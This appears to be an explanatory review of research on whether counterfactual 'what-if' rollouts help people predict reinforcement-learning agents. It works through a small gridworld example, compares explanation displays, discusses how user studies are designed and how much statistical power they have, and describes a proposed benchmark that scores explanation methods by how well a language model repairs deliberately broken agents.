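# Do What-If Rollouts Help People Predict Reinforcement-Learning Agents? The Evidence from User Studies

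## What is a what-if rollout, and what is it meant to help people do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Atari games, chess and StarCraft, and that steer simulated cars. Training usually produces a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs an action. Nobody can tell from the network's numbers what it will do in a new situation or which goal its behaviour serves. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such agents understandable to people. One of its ideas is the what-if rollout, which shows a person what the agent would have done, and what would have followed, if it had taken another action or started from another place.

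### A small gridworld

Twelve squares are enough to show how this works.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | coin | |
| 2 | | agent | pit | exit |
| 3 | | | | |

The agent starts in B2 and moves one square at a time, either up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Every move subtracts 1 point. The coin adds 1 point, but only once. Reaching the exit adds 10 points and entering the pit subtracts 10, and either one ends the episode.

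The *state* is everything in the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the agent's square and whether the coin is still there. An *action* is one of the four moves, and the *reward* is the points a move earns or loses. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces the field in this formal setting. The agent's *policy*, written π, is its rule for picking an action in each state. A *rollout* is the sequence of states and actions produced by running the policy.

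One more quantity does most of the work. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, E is the average over any randomness, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, the rewards are added without discounting, and a well-trained agent at B2 goes up because that gives the highest total. Going up leads past the coin to the exit, for rewards of −1, 0, −1 and 9, which add up to 7. Going down leads round the other side of the pit to the exit in the same number of moves but without a coin, for a total of 6. Going left wastes two moves, for a total of 5, and going right ends in the pit, for a total of −11.

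### Two ways to make a what-if rollout

To make a what-if rollout, a program lets the agent play until it reaches a decision of interest, such as the one in B2, and saves the state of the game. The agent's second-best action there is down, with a value of 6. The program forces that move, which puts the agent in B3, then lets the policy play for *k* more steps. With k = 3, the agent goes to C3, D3 and the exit. The program then reloads the saved state and records what the agent would have done without the forced move, which is to go to B1, C1, D1 and the exit. The viewer gets both recordings together. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) built a display of this kind, COViz, for simulated highway driving. They chose the second-best action because they assumed it was the most likely alternative and often the most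 informative one for a non-expert.

Only one step in that rollout is forced. The agent chooses the rest using its own policy, so the clip shows something about the agent as well as the maze.

The other construction changes where the agent begins. Imagine a second agent that explored little in training and always started in B2. It walks the top route exactly as the first agent does, but it has learned nothing useful about row 3. Recordings from B2 cannot tell the two apart. Put both in C3, though, and the first goes right and then up to the exit, while the second may well step straight up into the pit. (A forced step down from B2 might have exposed it too, row 3 being one move away. In a bigger maze the trouble could lie fifty moves off.)

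Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, make this argument with a grid of four rooms. An agent that always starts in the top-left room may take nearly the same path to its goal every time, so that no recording from training shows the top-right room, where someone may later use the agent. Their method pauses the agent at a random point in an ordinary run, lets a separate exploration policy steer it for a fixed number of steps, then returns control to the agent and records the rest. The steering guarantees that the agent can reach the new state, whereas arbitrary simulator states may be unreachable, and many may be nonsense, such as an agent standing in the pit with the game still running. Frost and colleagues expect these clips to help when the agent will later start somewhere unfamiliar but reachable, or when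 the environment changes in only a few places. They expect the clips to help little if the environment's physics change throughout.

### Other displays of consequences

Papers use the words "counterfactual" and "future" for half a dozen displays that have rather little in common. With the agent in B2, they would look like this:

| Display | What it would show on the grid | What it takes to make |
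|---|---|---|
| Forced-action rollout | The route under the pit beside the route over it | A simulator that can return to a saved state, or a learned model |
| Changed-start rollout | The agent's route from C3 | A simulator or learned model, and a way to reach C3 |
| Planner's predicted future | The squares and rewards the agent itself predicts for each move | An agent that plans ahead, with its model |
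| Clip of a similar moment | A recording from training of the agent leaving B2, or a square like it | Stored recordings |
| Verbal account of consequences | A sentence to the effect that going up collects the coin and going down does not | A simulator or learned model, and labels such as "next to the pit" |
| Counterfactual state | The same grid with the coin in C3, where the agent would go down | A program that can produce altered states |

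Rollouts of actions not taken are hard to get outside simulation, because only a simulator can return to a saved moment. A *world model*, which is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, can replace the simulator, but the viewer then sees only a prediction of what would have happened. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that running such a model forwards produces what-if trajectories. They add a reverse model that generates the state in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted.

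Some agents use a model to predict the results of their actions before choosing one. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies one that plays a strategy game built on StarCraft 2. The agent predicts what would follow from many combinations of its own and its opponent's moves, predicts again from each result, scores the outcomes and picks the best first move. A viewer who opens this tree of predictions can see how the agent reached its decision, including any mistakes. A what-if rollout from a simulator, by contrast, shows what would have happened, which may have played no part in the agent's choice.

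Replaying a recording takes the least computation of any way to show a possible future. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that finds a moment in the agent's training that resembles the present one and plays the video of what came next. This display cannot show an action the agent never tried in such a moment. The study also tested a description and chart of the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps, which on the grid would read −1, 0, −1, 9. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) presents a method that also learns such step-by-step forecasts for the actions an agent rejects, so a viewer could compare the forecast above with the one for going down, −1, −1, −1, 9.

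Words can do the same job. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, let the user ask about a whole course of action, along the lines of "why up and then right, instead of right to the wall and then up?" Their method turns the question into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's own action values:

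Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the learned values, and Q_I gives a bonus to the moves the user named. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the second policy follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's learned behaviour. The method simulates both policies for *n* steps, translates the states into labels (next to a trap, in the forest, at the goal) and reports which labels appear on only one path. It is designed mainly to show what the agent would do if it favoured the suggested moves, which forcing the moves one by one would not show.

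Unlike the other explanations, counterfactual states don't show a future. They are altered inputs that would change the agent's choice. If the coin moved from C1 to C3, the agent in B2 would go down; if the pit were deleted, it would go right. For Atari games, the altered screen has to look like a real one, so *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) and *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) use generative neural networks to draw it, the first for Space Invaders and the second for Pacman. Frost and colleagues also use the term "counterfactual states", but they mean the unfamiliar places from which their recordings start.

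### Saliency maps, strategy summaries and reward decomposition

What-if displays are an alternative to three better-known kinds of explanation. A *saliency map* is a picture that marks which parts of the input most influenced the agent's choice of action. One way to make it is to alter each part of the input in turn and measure how much the agent's output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) applied such maps to game-playing agents. On the grid, the map would probably highlight the coin and the pit, because the agent in B2 would go right if the pit were gone, and up and down would tie if the coin were gone. The map would show a viewer that both objects matter, but the viewer would have to guess how they affect the agent's choice.

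A *strategy summary* is a short set of clips or states selected to show how an agent behaves overall. (Researchers call it a global explanation, and call an account of one decision local.) Nobody has time to watch everything an agent does, so the selection is the whole method. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by what is at stake in it, the gap between the best and the worst action value:

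I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

On the usual route over the pit, B2 scores 7 − (−11) = 18 and C1, directly above the pit, scores 19, while B1 and D1 score 2 each. A summary of two moments would therefore show the agent at B2 and C1, the two squares beside the pit, avoiding it. It would not show row 3, because the agent never goes there. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, drawn from 50 simulated games of Ms. Pacman, and also tried a version that removed near-duplicates.

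*Reward decomposition* splits the agent's expected reward for each action into named kinds of reward and draws them as bars. Q(s, a) is the sum of one Q-value per kind. For going up from B2, the bars are −4 for moves, +1 for the coin and +10 for the exit. For going down, they are −4, 0 and +10. The two sets differ only in the coin, which is the complete reason for the agent's choice. No clip gives the reason that directly. But the agent must learn a separate value for each kind of reward, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, found that this can go wrong. In their own gridworld, an older training method learned each value as if the agent would pursue only that kind of reward. The resulting agent stood below a treasure and kept walking into a wall, while its bars showed expected reward from gold it would never collect.

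### Why it might work, and why it might not

The hypothesis behind what-if rollouts is that seeing the consequences of actions helps people predict what an agent will do, work out which goal it pursues, find its flaws, and trust it as much as it deserves. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide the practical uses into debugging, before release or after a failure, and teamwork between people and agents. The predictions can be fairly complex. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a task in which participants look at a strategy-game board and choose, from six options, the agent's plan for countering its opponent.

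There are decent reasons to expect rollouts to help. An agent is trained to maximize its total reward over a whole episode, so, as Towers and colleagues argue, explaining only the next action leaves out the objective that the action serves. People also tend to explain things by contrast, and a pair of clips has that form. On the grid, the clip of the lower route shows the coin that the agent gave up, and changing the start exposes the agent that walks into pits. For trust, Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car. Someone who can anticipate where the car will do badly can be ready to take the wheel.

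A bad choice of scenes is the most obvious way for what-if rollouts to fail. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that any account of single decisions needs a rule for picking which decisions to show. Ten flawless clips from B2 would leave most people confident in an agent that cannot cope with row 3. Frost and colleagues noticed that some of their participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. A scene can also be uninformative without misleading anyone. Suppose the coin were worth 3 points. After the forced step down, the agent would turn round and fetch it, since going back would now earn 8 points and carrying on only 7, and the what-if clip would show the usual route two moves late. Amitai and colleagues had this problem with their simulated highway. In states picked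 by the gap between action values, the cars steered straight back to their original path, so the two clips were almost identical.

Even a well-chosen pair of clips can have more than one explanation. The agent that goes up past the coin may be trying to get the coin, or it may tend to stay in the top row, and the viewer has to choose an explanation based on a handful of examples.

Rollouts can also give people too much to take in. In preliminary experiments for the Space Invaders study, participants who could go back to earlier examples or replay the videos were overwhelmed with data. The planning agent of Lam and colleagues considers 20 of its own moves against 10 of its opponent's, then 5 against 3 from each result, which makes 3,000 predicted end states for one decision. Their interface first shows a single path and lets the user expand the rest. Contrastive explanations are meant to reduce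 the amount of information by leaving out whatever two options share, but in the user study of *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), complete explanations were never worse than contrastive ones and participants often preferred them, at least while they stayed reasonably short.

Finally, the simulation may be wrong. Lam and colleagues found their agent predicting that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules of the game forbid. Such an error is useful to someone looking for flaws in an agent that plans with this model, but it misleads someone who wants to know how the game will go, because it looks just like the accurate predictions around it. A rollout can also mislead by omitting unlikely outcomes. If every move on the grid carried a small risk of slipping sideways, the walk along row 1 would occasionally end in the pit, but a clip of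 the single most probable run, one of the options that van der Waa and colleagues describe, would never show this.

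## How can an experiment tell whether people understand an agent?

Both sides have decent arguments, so researchers need to test these displays on people, but most papers in the field don't. Towers and colleagues report that Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. The preprint of the survey by Milani and colleagues, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had counted 12 of 49. A different survey with the same title, published in 2025, counted 55 of 238. The three proportions are all between 22% and 25%.

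### The tests in use

The studies that do involve people set them quite different tasks.

| Test | What the person has to say | Chance level | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which move the agent will make in this state | 25% with four moves | Where the moves are leading |
| Choice among continuations | Which of several clips or plans the agent will follow from here | 1 divided by the number of options | Little, if the wrong options are plausible; almost everything, if they look silly |
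| Success or failure | Whether the agent will reach the exit | 50% if both outcomes are equally common | How the agent will succeed or fail |
| Goal identification | Which reward function the agent learned from | 25% with four goals | How well the agent pursues the goal, and what it will do next |
| Picking the flawed agent | Which of two agents is worse | 50% | What the flaw is |
| Naming the cause of a failure | Why the agent walked into the pit | 1 divided by the number of options; none for free answers | Whether the person could repair the agent |

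These chance levels assume that a person who knows nothing picks at random, but people rarely do. On the grid, anyone can see that going right from B2 leads into the pit. Someone who rules out that move and guesses among the other three will score 33% with a competent agent, without knowing anything about that particular agent. If an agent reaches the exit in eight runs out of ten, a person who answers "success" every time scores 80%. People's preference for certain answers also distorts scores for goal identification. In Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pacman experiment, people who read only a description of the agent's next move chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times. Guessing in those proportions would score 36% on the agent that learned to survive and 15% on the one that learned to hunt ghosts.

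The tests also differ in how far ahead people must think. A person could predict single moves well without knowing what they are for. Goal identification is at the other extreme, and it takes a lot of work because researchers must train a separate agent for every reward function on the list. Continuations lie in between. *CausalXRL* offers six candidate plans, so the chance level is about 17%. If the options are recordings, the agent's real run is the right answer, but if they are descriptions of plans, somebody has to decide which plan the agent is following. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to do that and suggest that researchers may have to label the states by hand.

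Asking participants why an agent failed comes closest to what a developer needs, but written answers have to be scored, and scorers disagree. A list of possible causes avoids this problem but shows participants what to look for. Asking which of two agents is worse has a similar weakness, because participants learn from the question that something is wrong, which nobody would tell them outside an experiment.

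None of these tests works if the explanation contains the answer. A what-if display for B2 normally includes the move the agent actually made there, so asking for the next move at B2 would only check that people had watched the clip. The question has to be about a state that the clips did not show. Gyevnar and Towers describe another test, which asks what change to the scene would make the agent act differently. Counterfactual states reveal the answer to this test because the altered scene is such a change.

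### Ratings, and tasks that stand in for other tasks

Many studies instead ask people how well they understood the explanation or how much they trust the agent. Gyevnar and Towers argue that these ratings only record opinions and vary with the wording of the question and the choice of participants. They say researchers often claim success based on ratings without testing whether the explanation achieved its purpose. They want studies to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do.

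What to measure depends on what the explanation is for. For debugging, Gyevnar and Towers propose asking people to predict the agent's next action, its sub-goal, its overall goal and the change of state that would alter its choice, and measuring how long they take. For teaming, they propose measuring the score that people and agents achieve together, how often they get in each other's way, and the time taken. They would still collect ratings, to check whether people's confidence matches their performance. *BXRL* (2026), which proposes explaining an agent's habits, repeats their call for objective measures and rigorous user studies.

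Labels don't always show which kind of measure a study used. *ReShap* (2026) includes a "trust calibration task" in which participants watch pairs of game clips and rate on a five-point scale how much they trust each agent's decisions. Measuring calibration would require comparing these ratings with how often the agent is right.

Objective tests can also mislead if they give people a different task from the one the explanation is meant to support. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using a simulated AI that judged whether plates of food were above a certain fat content and was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four photos of similar plates or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy-task experiment, 183 people saw 24 plates with the explanations and the true fat content, and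 predicted what the AI would decide. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the help of the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar photos | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by, in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, when judging the food themselves | 37% | 63% |
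| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test missed a 15-point difference in how well people caught the AI's errors, and helping people catch errors is much of what an explanation is for. The ratings were misleading, because the people judging the food preferred and trusted the explanation style that left them right only about half the time when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly identical set-ups and got the same main results.

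They suspect effort is the reason. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can glance at the recommendation and move on. When another 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the photos, as people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made these 11 people pay attention.

How far this applies to reinforcement learning depends on who needs the explanation. Forward prediction is close to the actual task of someone supervising a self-driving car, but it is a proxy for the task of a developer looking for a bug or a player playing a game with the agent.

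### Choices that decide what a result means

The same study shows why the control group matters. People judged 46% of the plates correctly without any AI, 68% with recommendations but no explanations, and 74% with both. Without the group that got only recommendations, one might attribute the whole 28-point gain to the AI with explanations and miss that the explanations accounted for 6 points of it.

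Studies of what-if rollouts need a control condition that shows ordinary clips of the same total length. Two clips contain more footage than one, so people might do better simply because they watched the agent for longer. Another type of explanation is a weaker control, because rollouts could beat saliency maps even if both left people worse off than no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers want a no-explanation condition in every study, though they accept that it might be a plain sentence naming the agent's next action. Towers and colleagues included such a sentence as one of their four displays, and it is the closest their experiment has to a control.

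Researchers must also decide whether the same people see every display. Towers and colleagues showed all four displays to everyone, in random order. This cancels out differences in ability between people, but someone who has learned from a video how an agent behaves still knows it when they see the saliency map. Randomising the order spreads this advantage across the displays but doesn't remove it, so a useless display can look better than it is. Showing each display to a different group avoids the problem but requires more people.

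The results also depend on whose answers are counted. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 17 of 200 people from one experiment and 11 of 113 from the other based on their answers to common-sense questions, such as what colour the sky is. Towers and colleagues excluded anyone who got both of two introductory questions wrong, and they also asked a comprehension question about each display. They had no attention checks later in the survey and would add some if they ran it again. A question about the sky has nothing to do with the explanations, so it should remove people from every group equally. Excluding people who fail to understand a particular display is riskier. If a harder display loses more people, those who remain are more able, which raises its score without the display being any easier to understand.

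Experiments also differ in whether the explanation stays on the screen during the test. In *ReShap*, participants can see a simplified version of the agent's policy while they work out its next action, so the test measures whether they can follow the policy. If the explanation is taken away, the test measures what people have learned from it. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment of this second kind by Warren and colleagues, though it didn't involve reinforcement learning. People trained on questions about blood alcohol with explanations, then made predictions about new cases. They got 63.6% right after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% in the control group. Which version is fairer depends on the user, because a developer can keep a display open while working and a driver usually can't.

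### How large a gain can a small study detect?

A difference of 4.6 points, like the one between Warren's counterfactual and control groups, would be invisible in a small study. Suppose 10 people answer 10 questions each, every question has three options, and everyone is guessing. The expected score is 1/3. If all 100 answers were independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, would be

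SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ 100) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, because some people pay attention and others don't, and because one misunderstanding can make all ten answers wrong. The correlation between two answers from the same person, ρ, ranges from 0, when a person's answers are unrelated, to 1, when each person gets every answer right or every answer wrong. With *m* answers per person, the variance is multiplied by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the standard error by its square root. With ten answers per person and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the standard error is 4.7 × √2.8 = 7.9 points.

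A study with the usual 5% significance threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors. If the study compares two groups, each with its own error, the gain must be √2 times as large for the same chance of detection.

| ρ | Design effect | Standard error | Detectable gain over chance | Detectable gain over a control group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.7 points | 13 points | 19 points |
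| 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 18 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 22 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 25 | 36 |

If ρ is 0.2 and the control group scores 33%, the explanation has to raise scores to about 64% for the study to be likely to detect the improvement. The true threshold is slightly higher, because the formula assumes a sample larger than ten people. A null result from such a study therefore provides almost no evidence about modest gains.

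Asking each person more questions barely helps. Doubling the questions to 20 per person raises the equivalent number of independent answers from 36 to 42, whereas doubling the number of people raises it to 71. If the same ten people answered ten questions with the explanation and ten without, the smallest gain the study could detect would fall from 31 points to about 17, provided that a person's ability affects their score equally in both conditions and that answering in one condition doesn't affect their answers in the other. With separate groups, researchers would need about 100 people in each to detect a 10-point gain.

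Some studies treat answers from the same person as independent. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 people made 400 judgments, each time choosing which of four objectives best described a set of a language model's responses. It compares the results with the 25% chance level using a binomial test, which assumes independence. If the correlation between one person's answers were ρ = 0.1, then at 20 answers per person, the 400 judgments would be only as informative as about 138 independent ones. A large enough effect would still be statistically significant after correcting for this, but a borderline one might not be.

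Small samples also make teaming studies hard to interpret. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who received written or spoken explanations from their AI teammate averaged 114 points in a game, against 125 for people who received none. There were 24 people in the explanation groups and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136), so it is unclear whether the explanations lowered scores.

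### Scoring explanations by repairs

Adequate experiments with people are slow and expensive. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose handing the job to a language model. Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, which they described in August, starts from agents that the researchers have deliberately broken. One lives on a small treasure grid and has learned with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, so it settles for small treasures nearby. A language model that can write and run code (they give Claude Opus 4.8 as an example) receives the source code, the broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. It then tries to repair the agent. A separate program that the coder cannot alter measures how well the repaired agent performs:

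repair score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken), cut off at 0 and 1

P_broken is the agent's performance before the repair, P_post is its performance after the repair, and P_clean is the performance of an agent that was never broken. If these are 2, 6 and 7 points, the score is (6 − 2)/(7 − 2), or 0.8.

A good coder might fix the agent without any explanation, so every method has to beat a coder that gets none. If that coder reaches 5 points, it scores 0.6 and the method earns credit for the remaining 0.2. For comparison, another coder gets a plain description of the bug. The planned methods include saliency maps, reward decomposition, strategy summaries and a counterfactual analysis based partly on the work of van der Waa and colleagues, but none corresponds exactly to a pair of what-if clips. Rachum and colleagues considered judging whether the coder had identified the root cause,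 but decided that such judgments would be too subjective for a main measure.

They also hypothesize that some explanations will hurt, so that for at least one combination of bug and method the coder will do significantly worse than with no method. They expect this when an explanation strongly emphasizes a symptom that is real but isn't the cause. For the agent in the earlier grid that never explored row 3, a saliency map might correctly mark the pit as important, and the coder might then waste its effort on the penalty for falling in. To detect harm, they would use the score without the cut-off at 0, which turns negative if the attempted repair makes the agent worse. ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark in which a language model had to make predictions with the help of explanations, is a discouraging precedent. According to Rachum and colleagues, no explanation method there beat having no explanation.

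They have doubts about using a language model in place of people. The model reads structured text differently from how people look at pictures, it may remember common bugs from its training data, and its score may depend on how well someone has packaged the method for it. They still think a method that fails to help the model is unlikely to help a person. This seems doubtful for what-if rollouts, since people take in a moving scene at a glance and the model works through a command line. The benchmark's bugs may also be too easy to find without an explanation. A capable coder could spot an odd discount factor of 0.3 in the source code without looking at the agent's behaviour.

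The closest evidence on whether language models can stand in for human participants is mixed. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 language models versions of five human studies, none about reinforcement learning, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. The average agreement was 0.65, on a scale from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. In the study most like repair work, healthcare professionals had used one of three dashboards to improve a classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 scored −0.50 on that study, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.51. With only three dashboards to rank, this result is too uncertain to be strong evidence for or against using models in place of people.

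Rachum and colleagues intend to treat EvalXRL as a filter until they have compared the coder's verdicts with those of about 12 people with software engineering experience. Their paper describes a study design and plans a pilot run, and no results seem to have appeared by October 2026.

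## Do rollouts help people forecast an agent's moves and its success?

Frost and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether what-if rollouts help people forecast what an agent will do. Their method steers the agent to an unfamiliar place, then returns control to it. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each one ten clips of an agent in Minigrid, a simple gridworld that in this study had four connected rooms and a goal. Each worker then answered ten questions about what the agent would do from other starting points.

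### Forecasting from an unfamiliar room

One group saw ten random ordinary runs. A second saw the runs containing the ten moments when the agent was most certain of its next move, an older way of finding "critical" states. The agent always started in the top-left room in both groups' clips. The third group saw what-if clips, which started in places throughout the four rooms. Everyone watched ten clips, so the what-if group didn't see more examples than the others.

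In the continuation test, the agent had trained in the top-left room and usually failed when it started from the room used in the test. (The paper describes that room as bottom-right in one sentence and top-right in the next.) Participants saw the start of a run there and had to pick the agent's real continuation from three videos. The other two videos showed agents that Frost and colleagues had written, one that always reached the goal and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the success test, participants only had to say whether the agent would reach the goal.

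| Clips | True continuation picked | People | Success or failure predicted | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 10 | 63.2% | 19 |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 10 | 64.1% | 17 |
| What-if (changed start) | 36.4% | 10 | 69.0% | 21 |
| Guessing | 33.3% | | 50% | |

The ten people in the group that scored 4% must have had a reason to prefer a wrong video. Ten random guesses would all be wrong less than 2% of the time, and these people answered ten questions each and got almost all of them wrong. The clips they had watched showed an agent that started in the top-left room and usually reached the goal, but never showed it in the test room. One of the three videos they chose from showed an agent reaching the goal from the test room too. Anyone who assumed that a competent agent is competent everywhere would have picked that video every time and scored zero. Frost and colleagues don't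 report which wrong videos people chose, but they did notice participants assuming this. Choosing clips by the agent's certainty hardly helped, because a run from the top-left room doesn't visit the test room, however carefully someone selects it.

The what-if clips did show the agent in the test room, and people who saw them did significantly better than both other groups. But they scored only 36.4%, 3 points above guessing. With ten people, and assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, as in the earlier power calculation, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 52%.

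The same average could also have arisen in at least two ways. Everybody may have guessed, or a third of the group may have understood how the agent fails in that room while the rest kept picking the successful impostor. Individual scores would show which happened, but the paper gives only averages. Guessers would mostly get three or four answers right out of ten, while a divided group would have some people near ten and others near zero.

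Either way, this is a poor result on an easy test. If the what-if clips covered the four rooms evenly, two or three of the ten would have begun in the test room and shown the agent failing there in its usual way, which nearly gives people the answer. Frost and colleagues also call the correct and incorrect behaviours easy to distinguish. So the experiment is good evidence that unrepresentative clips mislead people, but it isn't evidence that people can forecast well from representative ones.

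The groups did not differ significantly on the success test. It used two agents, each able to reach the goal from only one of four rooms (the top-left for one, the bottom-right for the other), and asked about starts in all four. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, higher than any of the groups. The differences of 5 or 6 points in favour of the what-if clips could easily be noise, but they could also be real. With about 20 people per group, and on the same assumption about correlated answers, the study had a good chance of detecting only a gap of 22 points or more.

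The what-if clips also relied on a hand-written exploration policy, which a real application might not have. It picked a reachable square at random and walked the agent there, so people reached the 36.4% with nearly ideal coverage of scenes. Frost and colleagues chose this policy to test whether varied scenes help, without also testing how well an algorithm explores. In an environment too complicated for a hand-written policy, a learned one would have to find the scenes and would probably miss some.

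### How much information a rollout contains

Poor forecasts can come from clips that lack the information or from people who fail to use it. Machine predictors help separate these causes, because a neural network trained on enough examples can learn to use much of the information available. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained such predictors on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make the level unsolvable by getting a box stuck. One task was to predict the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. Random guessing would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. The other task was to predict whether the agent would step on a particular blue square within five moves.

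Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan by trying out moves in a learned world model. After training on 50,000 moves, a predictor given only MuZero's current state and move got all five next moves right 40% of the time. When it was also given MuZero's plan, it did so 87% of the time. Copying the plan could hardly have achieved 100%, since MuZero replans at every step and sometimes departs from its earlier plan.

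The other two agents, DRC and IMPALA, have no world model. For these, Chung and colleagues trained one separately, ran the agent inside it for five steps from the current state and gave the rollout to the predictor. These predictors did even better than the ones given plans, both on moves and on the blue square. Giving predictors the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the prediction of moves somewhat but didn't help with the blue square. The square has no effect on reward, so the agents may not represent it. This is a point in favour of simulation, because people often care about events that don't affect the agent's reward.

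These results depend on the world model. Chung and colleagues degraded it in three ways: they made the model much smaller, cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves at random, and displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position. The small model produced a rollout in which the agent pushed a box through a wall. In the other two cases, the agent gradually faded from the predicted images or vanished. People's accuracy in predicting moves generally fell more with the simulated rollouts than with the plans. A planner can work with a rough model as long as the model's rewards and values are about right, but an agent in a badly simulated world encounters states unlike any it saw in training and starts to behave differently. For the blue square, neither the rollouts nor the plans were consistently more robust.

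A rollout from a good model can therefore contain nearly everything needed to forecast the next few moves. It doesn't follow that the people in Frost's experiment wasted information that a machine would have used. The machine had up to 50,000 examples, while they had ten clips. More importantly, the machine's rollout began in the state that the question was about and followed the agent's own choices, so the predictor could mostly copy it. A person who saw that rollout would hardly need to forecast either. Frost's participants had to apply what they had learned from one set of starting points to another, as would a driver who studied clips of a car last week and has no simulator to consult on the road.

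### Letting people ask "why not?"

Frost's method chooses the scenes for the viewer. The method that van der Waa and colleagues proposed in 2018 starts from a user's question, so it might show people the comparison they need. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster, and the user asks why it doesn't go right to the wall and then up. To simulate that route, the method adds a bonus to the agent's value for "right" in every simulated state, and to its value for "up" once there is a wall on the right. Each bonus has to be just large enough to give the user's move a higher value than the one the agent learned.

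The bonus fades with the distance *d* between the simulated state and the real one, according to the weight

w = e^(−(d/σ)²)

The setting σ controls how far the suggestion reaches. If σ is 2 squares, the bonus has 37% of its full strength 2 squares away, 2% at 4 squares and practically none at 6. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps, here 6, so that the rollout includes the agent's return to its usual behavior. Another setting controls how strictly the agent follows the suggestion. At one extreme, it makes the suggested move whenever it is close enough to the real state. At the other, it may depart from the suggestion if doing so creates more chances to follow it later.

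The paper is sometimes cited as evidence about explanations, but its pilot survey didn't ask participants to predict what the agent would do. The 82 participants saw pairs of explanations for the monster grid and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. The explanations covered either the next action or the whole policy, and either listed every consequence or gave only the contrast with the second-best option. Afterwards, participants said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move on this grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. These preferences also don't establish which explanations help people predict the agent, since the food experiments of Buçinca and colleagues showed that people can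 prefer the explanation that helps them less.

Later work lets users ask a wider range of questions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to turn a user's question into one of three alternatives: a different action sustained for some time, a different style of acting (such as more aggressive or more conservative), or an entirely different control policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers work up to 2025, uses the term "counterfactual sequence" for methods that compare the agent's path with such an alternative. These methods differ mostly in whether they compare the rewards, the actions or the kinds of risk along the two paths.

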